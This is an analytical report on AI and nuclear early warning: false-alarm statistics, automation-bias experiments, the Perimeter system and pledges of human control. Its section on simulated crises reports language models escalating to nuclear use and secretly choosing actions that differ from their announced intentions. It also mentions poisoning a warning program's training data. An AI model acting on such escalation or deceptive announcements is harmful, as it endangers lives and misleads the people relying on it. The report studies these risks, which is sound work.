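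### What one alarm is worth

Attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much:

**Odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, but it also raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack, or about once a year. Over 100 million hours there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

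| Chance of attack before the alarm | Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One sensor | 1% |
| One in a million | Two independent sensors | 99% |
| One in a million | Two sensors, the second repeating the first one's error one time in ten | 9% |
| One in 1,000 (a crisis) | One sensor | 91% |

Faster processing does not change these percentages. If software delivered the first sensor's alarm at minute one instead of minute four, the president would learn three minutes sooner of an alarm that had a 1 per cent chance of being true. Confirmation from a second, independent sensor would be far more useful than the extra three minutes.

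In October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that the White House switchboard could have connected the president instantly, but that the president would have had only uncertain data. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted impact time passed, and the duty officer decided not to bring in Brown and Brzezinski. The radar had detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

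The crisis figure of 91 per cent depends on a guess about how likely an attack was before the alarm. If that chance was one in 100,000, the figure falls to 9 per cent. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces, testing equipment and perhaps jamming each other. If they became ten times as common, the 91 per cent would fall to about 50 per cent.

A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. Suppose that a working radar, with the same 99 per cent detection rate, detects nothing after the crisis alarm. The chance of a real attack then drops from 91 per cent to 9 per cent. Similar reasoning showed that the attacks reported in 1979 and 1980 were false. It works only if the radar would have detected the weapon. If the weapon were a low-flying cruise missile that the radar had only an even chance of detecting, the chance of a real attack would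 fall only to 83 per cent. Weapons that can evade one kind of sensor therefore make false alarms harder to dismiss, even if nobody fires them.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting helps if new evidence will arrive before the deadline and could change the decision. In the earlier launch-on-warning comparison, V is what leaders gain by firing missiles they would otherwise lose, and C is the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Suppose leaders receive the crisis alarm, which has a 91 per cent chance of being real, and an independent radar will report in a few minutes.

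C is the harm of an unprovoked nuclear war, and V is the value of saving some silo missiles. If C is no larger than V, waiting for the radar is worthwhile only if leaders would lose less than about 9 per cent of V by waiting. If C is five times V, they should wait even if they would lose almost half of V. If C is ten times V, firing on the first alarm is not worthwhile at all. Few people would put C as low as ten times V, so on most reasonable values the radar is worth waiting for. If C is a hundred times V, even two independent alarms on an ordinary day would not quite justify a launch.

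The case for waiting is weaker if no independent evidence will arrive before the deadline, as could happen with a glide vehicle, because the president would then learn nothing new until the weapon landed.

More data from the same sensor can also resolve an ambiguous warning. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

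Knowing the order in which sensors should report an attack can shorten the wait. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described a seven-minute alarm caused by a computer error at a radar in the northern United States. That radar would have been one of the last sensors to detect a Soviet attack. Since no earlier sensor had reported anything, an attack was very unlikely from the start.

Commanders can also take reversible steps while they wait. Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the bombers' engines because it protected the aircraft without committing anyone to an attack. Even a reversible step carries some risk if the other side is watching. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out.

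### What machine learning could add

Machine learning could remove some false alarms before they reach a commander. A program trained on satellite images might distinguish sunlight on clouds from rocket exhaust better than the Soviet software did in 1983. Another might match a radar track to an old rocket body that was due to fall, like the one that caused a false alarm in October 1979. A language model could search launch notices and flag that a rocket launched from Andøya matched one that Norway had announced.

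The gain would be limited. In the invented example, cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the probability that a single alarm on an ordinary day is genuine from 1 per cent to 9. That is no better than adding a second sensor that repeats a tenth of the first one's errors.

Simpler measures than machine learning would have prevented some of the historical alarms. After June 1980 NORAD installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to other command posts, and stopped using the attack format for routine line checks. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that in most situations they should compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

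### Why its accuracy would be uncertain

Engineers could measure a warning program's false-alarm rate fairly well, because there are many hours without an attack in which to test it. About 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or nearly three and a half years, would give them 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000 hours. They could not measure its detection rate in the same way without data from real attacks. Test launches show what a missile looks like to sensors, but not a thousand missiles at once with jamming, decoys and damaged sensors. A claim that the program detects 99 per cent of attacks would therefore describe its performance on simulated attacks.

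Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide. If an attack occurs in one hour out of a million, a program that always reports "no attack" is right 99.9999 per cent of the time.

A program trained on simulated attacks would probably report an attack with high confidence if someone fed it a simulation by mistake, as happened to the warning system in November 1979. That error was exposed because the sensors, which were not part of the simulation, had detected nothing. Test data entered the warning system as real twice more in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that in one of these cases all the users had received 72 hours' notice of the test, so they recognised the problem at once. A program would also need this kind of outside information, and designers cannot foresee everything that might matter.

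Many classifiers also handle unfamiliar inputs badly because they divide their confidence among only the categories they have learned, such as missile, aircraft and cloud. They have to put anything new in one of these categories, and may do so with a high score. Designers can make the program flag inputs unlike the training data. But a real nuclear attack would also be unlike anything the sensors had recorded, so the program could flag it too, when leaders most needed a clear answer.

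A program could also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose it takes political tension into account and reports a 91 per cent chance of attack. Officers who then raise the figure because relations are tense have counted the tension twice. Applying the example's thousandfold increase in the prior a second time would turn 91 per cent into 99.99. Officers could avoid this error if the program showed what the sensor data alone implied and listed the other information it had used.

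Deliberate deception is harder to allow for than accidental error, because an opponent chooses the error. The Bayesian example treats false alarms as accidents that occur in each sensor at a known rate. An attacker who understood the software could design decoys or false signals to fool it, or corrupt its training data. If the attacker could deceive satellites and radars together, agreement between them would no longer give the protection the calculation assumes. Past performance would be a poor guide to this risk, because an opponent would have good reason to save the method for a war.

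An attacker might also want to trigger false alarms. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms could lead officers to ignore a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews who had coped well with erroneous data could have handled a real attack if someone had deliberately fed them such data first. A program that learned from each false alarm to discount similar signals could make that tactic more effective.

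## How time pressure and machine advice affect judgement

Governments that promise to keep a human in control rely on that person to notice when a program is wrong. But someone with the legal power to decide can still lack the time or information to use it well. In Blair's timeline, a president gets a one-minute briefing and seven minutes to think, and never sees the sensor tracks that software discarded or the plans it ranked too low to display.

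### How options narrow before the decision

Suppose planning software has to cut the sixty combined plans in the earlier example to three for the president's briefing. If it ranks them by how many enemy missiles each would destroy, all three will be strikes. Waiting for the radars or calling the other government would destroy none, so the software will leave those options out. The president could still choose to wait, but would have to think of it without help.

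In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of military uses of artificial intelligence, Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn that the way a program frames a choice can weaken people's judgement. They report no experiment of their own to test this.

The order in which information arrives matters too. People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, a habit psychologists call anchoring. Researchers measure the pull of advice by how far it moves someone's estimate:

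**Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose an officer puts the chance of a real attack at 10 per cent, sees a program's figure of 90 per cent and settles on 50. The officer has moved 40 of the 80 percentage points towards the program's figure, so the weight given to its advice is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. A weight of zero means the officer ignored the program, and one means the officer adopted its figure. If the officer sees the program's figure before making an independent estimate, nobody can tell how much of the final judgement came from the machine.

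Questioning the program's confidence figure takes time, because an adviser has to ask why it is so high and someone who knows has to answer. If each exchange took ninety seconds, seven minutes would allow four exchanges and leave one minute for everything else. The two minutes that remain when submarine-launched missiles threaten Washington would allow one exchange.

People show automation bias when they rely on a program more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by failing to act because no alert appeared. They make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, when they reject a program that is more accurate than they are.

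### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, described the adviser as either fully tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

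Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Their background in AI made a modest difference. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

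These percentages measure how often people deferred to the machine's advice, not how often they were wrong to do so. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that comes closer to measuring error. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It tested for automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

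When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they did not vary the training, so the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent. Adjusting for the practice score may not remove that advantage, because the score comes from only five rounds. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier.

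In both experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A warning officer would often see the computer's assessment first, which could make the officer rely on it more. Neither experiment could test whether people miss a danger because the software gave no warning.

That second error may be harder to prevent in nuclear warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A warning program that correctly reports "no attack" on every shift for years would give its operators little practice in doubting it.

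### Whether less time means more reliance

In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants who received AI advice switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured picture, so the results do not isolate the effect of time.

In a cleaner test, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. In each session they had a time limit for half the images.

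The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer when using the AI. These errors were no more common under time pressure, but they were larger because the experts relied more heavily on the AI when rushed. Across the whole experiment, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own.

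If the same pattern held in a warning centre, a rushed officer might accept wrong advice no more often than an unhurried one, but would make larger errors when they did. This is a cautious reading of a small study of one medical task. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and another in which they relied on it less.

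More time does not reliably make people more sceptical of AI advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, summarises an experiment in which people became more likely to accept AI recommendations when they had more time to decide. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, but worse at accepting its help when it was right. Participants seem to have set their own pace, though, so they may have taken longer because the cases were harder. When the stakes were higher, they tended to defer more to wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

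*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes another experiment in which, under time pressure, showing the machine's advice first produced faster answers than the alternatives at similar accuracy. Designers who want speed therefore have a reason to use this order, but it would remove the independent first judgement that lets an officer notice a disagreement with the software. A warning centre could preserve some of that judgement by having one officer record an assessment from the sensor data before seeing the program's score, though in Blair's timeline that officer would have less than three minutes to do it.

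### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which were supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from incoming missiles. The identification equipment sends a radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer.

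Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdown as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and established practice made it worse by favouring the automated settings. The weapon's normal operation already leaned towards accepting the computer's classification, so the soldiers supervising it had to interrupt that process and find grounds for disagreeing with it to prevent the shootdown.

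Telling the crews to be more sceptical would have helped only if they had other evidence to check. The equipment that should have contradicted a false classification also had problems. Nuclear warning officers would be in a similar position if the same software fault affected both their infrared and radar displays.

The comparison is limited because a Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may be killed by it, while a president with submarines at sea can hesitate and still retaliate. Two accidents also cannot show how often crews trusted the system too much, since that would require counting the times they followed it and were right.

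Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A rule telling operators to overrule the computer whenever they had doubts would not have saved the airliner.

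Experiments also suggest that people underuse good advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved their judgements only about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice on average. Moving halfway would generally be reasonable if the advice were honest and independent.

Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. Those are shares of all the AI trials, and the advice was right in only about half of them, so taken literally, the figures mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. It seems more likely that the count includes many participants whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who kept it. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. Their finding that training reduces over-reliance without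 reducing distrust is therefore uncertain.

### How far these people resemble national leaders

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, not senior officials in the White House. This makes the experiment more relevant to radar operators, but it is also a reason not to apply the results directly to presidents.

Cadets are a better guide to young officers. Many will go on to command soldiers, and they study military decisions and AI. But a 22-year-old sorting pictures for a little course credit is very different from an experienced officer on duty at NORAD. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

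It is hard to guess whether a national leader would rely on AI advice more or less than the people in these studies. Among the pathologists, those with more experience and self-confidence relied less on the AI, and leaders are usually confident. But the pathologists were experts in the task. A president who has never studied a missile track has little basis for questioning a program's interpretation of one, and in Horowitz and Kahn's survey the people who did worst in the practice rounds switched their answers most often after AI advice.

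Leaders also make decisions with other people. An adviser who distrusts the software could stop a mistake, or everyone on the call could accept the same display and take their agreement as confirmation that it is correct. These experiments tested people one at a time, so they cannot show which outcome is more likely. They best support the narrower conclusion that experts can accept wrong advice even on tasks they know well, and that the effect of a deadline depends on the task.

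### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The quality of machine advice matters as much as how people react to it. Several research teams have asked language models to choose actions in imaginary crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight invented countries for a simulated fortnight, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five escalated suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment more cautiously, saying that most of the models escalated and that nuclear use was rare.

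In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play against each other as the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

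At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes. The percentages in the table cover every side a model played, including both sides of its game against itself, but the wins exclude that game.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
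|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

These figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts any action at or above the level of tactical use, and some of the higher levels are threats. He would therefore count a model that went straight from conventional fighting to a strategic threat, even if it had not detonated a nuclear weapon.

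GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. According to Payne's main account, it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both choices into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes contradict this account by describing all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

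### What a deadline changed

Twelve of Payne's games had a stated deadline. Nine did not, although they stopped after 40 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with one. Claude escalated to about the same level in both kinds of game.

Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The games with deadlines included a regime fighting for survival and a country that feared a nuclear first strike, and either situation might have provoked escalation without a time limit. A cleaner experiment would run each scenario with and without a deadline, changing only the sentence that sets it.

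The deadline also differed from the one a president would face. A model that was behind on the final turn lost the game, so a desperate gamble could hardly worsen its result, whereas a president who waits past the missiles' flight time can still retaliate. A written deadline also doesn't rush a language model the way an urgent decision rushes a person. The time limit is information about the game, and the model can still generate its full answer.

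### A larger test with lower rates

Jensen and colleagues tested eight American and Chinese models on a much larger set of questions. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

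In the escalation scenarios, the models had five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional use, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

The gap between these results and Payne's arises partly because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games averaged about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models had an aggressive opponent, a contest to win and many more ways to escalate. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models alone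 cannot explain the difference.

Small changes to the question also affected the answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent of the time when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The researchers did not test the effect of a deadline.

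Asking the same question again could also change the answer. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An adviser who asked only once would not see this variation. But consistent answers were not necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

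### Why a game is a poor guide to an advisory system

In these tests the models chose actions, while an advisory system would give recommendations to people who could reject them. Those people might correct a reckless recommendation, or automation bias might lead them to accept it. Testing which happens would require an experiment in which officers handled the same crisis with and without the model's advice, under different time limits. Jensen and colleagues list the interaction between people and models as a subject for further research.

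Unlike real advisers, the models in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios also had to choose from menus that gave them no way to ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. In a false alarm, a request for more information could be an adviser's most valuable recommendation. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

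A deployed system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its behaviour. It might only summarise reports, in which case the main danger would be that it left out evidence that an alarm was false. A test of how often a model chooses nuclear use would not detect that failure.

Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison group, so it is also unclear how people would have answered the same questions. Payne and the benchmark team both cite an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. That simulation had no nuclear options, so it provides no human rate of nuclear use to compare with their results.

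OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each released newer models than those tested in the two 2026 studies, and there appears to be no published test of the newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they tested. Newer models could be more or less restrained, and GPT-5.2's change of behaviour in Payne's games suggests that a test without a deadline might not reveal the difference.

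## Automatic retaliation and promises of human control

The best argument for a system that automatically launches missiles after a country's leaders are dead is that it could make a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who doubt a warning may fire anyway if they expect to die before they can give another order. If they were sure their forces would retaliate without them, they could wait to see whether anything exploded.

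In the earlier comparison, assured retaliation lowers V, the gain from firing before an attack lands, because leaders can wait and still retaliate. If C, the harm of a war over a false alarm, is ten times V, leaders should fire only if they are more than about 91 per cent sure that the attack is real. If assured retaliation cut V to a tenth of its value, that threshold would rise to 99 per cent.

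Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems, told Wired magazine in 2009 that the purpose of the Soviet system, Perimeter, was to calm hot-headed leaders, who would know that revenge was certain whatever happened.

The argument holds only if leaders trust the system to act after an attack and never without one, and if some missiles survive to receive the order. A government can also get much of the same assurance by delegating launch authority to commanders instead of a machine. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Delegation keeps a person in charge, but it increases the number of people who could launch by mistake.

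### How Perimeter works, by most accounts

The Soviet Union brought Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, into service in the mid-1980s and kept it secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers who spoke after the Cold War. By the usual account, three things have to happen before the system can lead to a launch:

- Leaders or the General Staff switch it on, which they would do in a crisis.
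- Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure indicate that a nuclear weapon has exploded on the country's territory.
- The system checks its communications link to the leadership and finds it dead.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that launch authority then passes to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Other accounts add that the crew there would fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The American missile-borne transmitter of the 1960s worked in a similar way.

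Perimeter responds to signs of a nuclear explosion, so a satellite that mistook sunlight for a missile could not trigger it. A false trigger would require both a false sign of a nuclear explosion and a broken communications link. Heavy conventional bombing around Moscow might cause both by shaking the ground, raising the air pressure and cutting the cables. The radiation sensors would then provide the main evidence that no nuclear weapon had gone off.

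### What remains in dispute about Perimeter

Former insiders disagree about whether a human makes the final decision to launch. In 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer about a system that could launch all the missiles automatically once leaders had activated it. Other insiders said that the Soviet military had considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Most specialists now believe that there is a crew in the bunker. The crew's instructions are secret, so it is unclear whether they could refuse to launch once all the conditions were met.

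Former American officials also describe the system differently. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that only Russia really has an automated decision system. He thinks this is because Russia's leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons and because its military is less professional than the American one. This explanation does not fit well with a design that gives the final decision to a junior crew. It fits the command rockets better, since they would carry an order from the bunker to the missiles, bypassing every commander in between.

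In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. No public evidence shows how Russia has updated it since, or whether it uses machine learning.

Perimeter also seems unlikely to have had the calming effect Yarynich described, because Russia still appears to plan for launch on warning decades after the system entered service. Its leaders may not trust Perimeter enough to rely on it, or they may want to save their silo missiles as well as guarantee some retaliation. Perimeter can help only with guaranteeing retaliation.

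### North Korea's 2022 law

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law giving Kim Jong Un sole power over the country's nuclear weapons. The law also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command and control system.

North Korea's law does not describe an automated launch system. "Automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose their leader, which would be delegation rather than automation. North Korea has published nothing about sensors that would detect an attack on its command system, or about who would judge that an attack had happened.

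The North Korean law has a looser trigger than Perimeter. Perimeter requires a nuclear explosion and a broken communications link, while the law requires only an attack, even a conventional one, that puts the command system in danger. The law is probably meant to deter South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim at the start of a war. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons.

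If Kim believes that his forces would avenge him, he has less reason to fire early. But his officers could then be the ones to make a mistake. A unit that lost contact with Pyongyang during a conventional air campaign would have to decide whether bombs had cut an ordinary telephone line or hit the command system. The same law allows nuclear use when an attack merely appears imminent, so Kim has also kept the option of firing first.

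### The proposal for an American system

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed a US counterpart in War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones were leaving a president too little time to respond before an attack crippled the command system. They concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

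The danger of such a system depends mainly on its trigger. If it acted only after nuclear explosions, it would have the same advantage as Perimeter. To fire before incoming missiles landed, it would have to rely on warning data, so a false alarm would cause a launch. Speed was the reason for the proposal, so a system that waited for explosions would meet only part of the need Lowther and McGiffin described.

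Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, rejected the idea within weeks. He said nobody was keener than he was to bring artificial intelligence into the military, but nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are more hopeful than most about artificial intelligence in nuclear forces, wrote in 2021 that a human must always choose the targets and decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

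Schwartz and Horowitz collect examples of automation failures relevant to nuclear command and control. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX acted on faulty sensor readings and caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but recovery would not be possible after a nuclear launch.

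The closest example is a Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The program could not launch anything, but if an automatic launch system had used such an estimate, the officials' bias would have affected the launch decision.

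An opponent might also attack the software. In a series of war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many of the players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. The players were officers, officials and academics, and the results do not give a rate for real crises.

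McGuire objects that an automatic system would add a lot of risk for little benefit, because the United States trains its crews to obey a valid order and has planned extensively for an attack that kills the president. American submarines strengthen his point, because their crews would survive to receive an order from the president's successor.

### Experiments on automated threats

Governments might also automate launches to frighten an opponent. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then knows that swerving is the only way to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system could work the same way if it removed a leader's ability to back down.

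Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people would find such a threat more convincing. Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. Either Putin keeps the decision to launch, or Russia switches on an artificial intelligence system that will launch as soon as its sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

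Everyone read the first version and answered questions about it. Members of the public then read one of the two nuclear threats, chosen at random, while members of Parliament read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one in which Putin decides.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
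| Expected chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | Slightly lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz told people in the first public survey that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". They removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might let someone override the computer. This made the test harder and more realistic.

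The results for MPs are the most relevant, because MPs are closer to real decisions, but these results are also the weakest. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if Putin decided and 39.1 per cent if the computer did. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, but did not test, that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought that backing down from one would be easier to justify. With 117 participants and several outcomes, one modest difference could also be due to chance.

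Making the nuclear threat explicit had more effect than automating it. In the first public survey, 35 per cent of people thought Russian nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat, automated or not. The drawback for Russia was that explicit threats also made people more hostile to it and more willing to raise defence spending. Automating the threat did not measurably increase either reaction.

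The experiments are also limited because participants in all three samples were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a government would have to work out whether the threat was a bluff, and the long argument over Perimeter suggests that it might never know. All the participants were British, and none faced any consequences.

The imagined system also differs from Perimeter in purpose. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not frighten anyone, though it might have reassured Soviet leaders. A system designed to make threats has to be public and respond to something well short of a nuclear attack. It would make accidental war more likely, and Schwartz and Horowitz say that states should not build one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect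 that automated decisions might nevertheless appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, whatever assurances governments have given.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some public statement in favour of human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, whose wording varies a great deal.

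Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but the weapon does not need permission to act. By the usual account, Perimeter has a human in the loop, since a crew in the bunker has to act before anything launches.

| Commitment | Who made it | What humans are to control | Legal force | Who could check |
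|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise | Nobody outside each government |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | Nobody outside each government |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | United States | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in US law | Congress |
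| White paper, November 2025 | China | "Ultimate responsibility", and control of relevant weapons | Political promise | Nobody outside the government |
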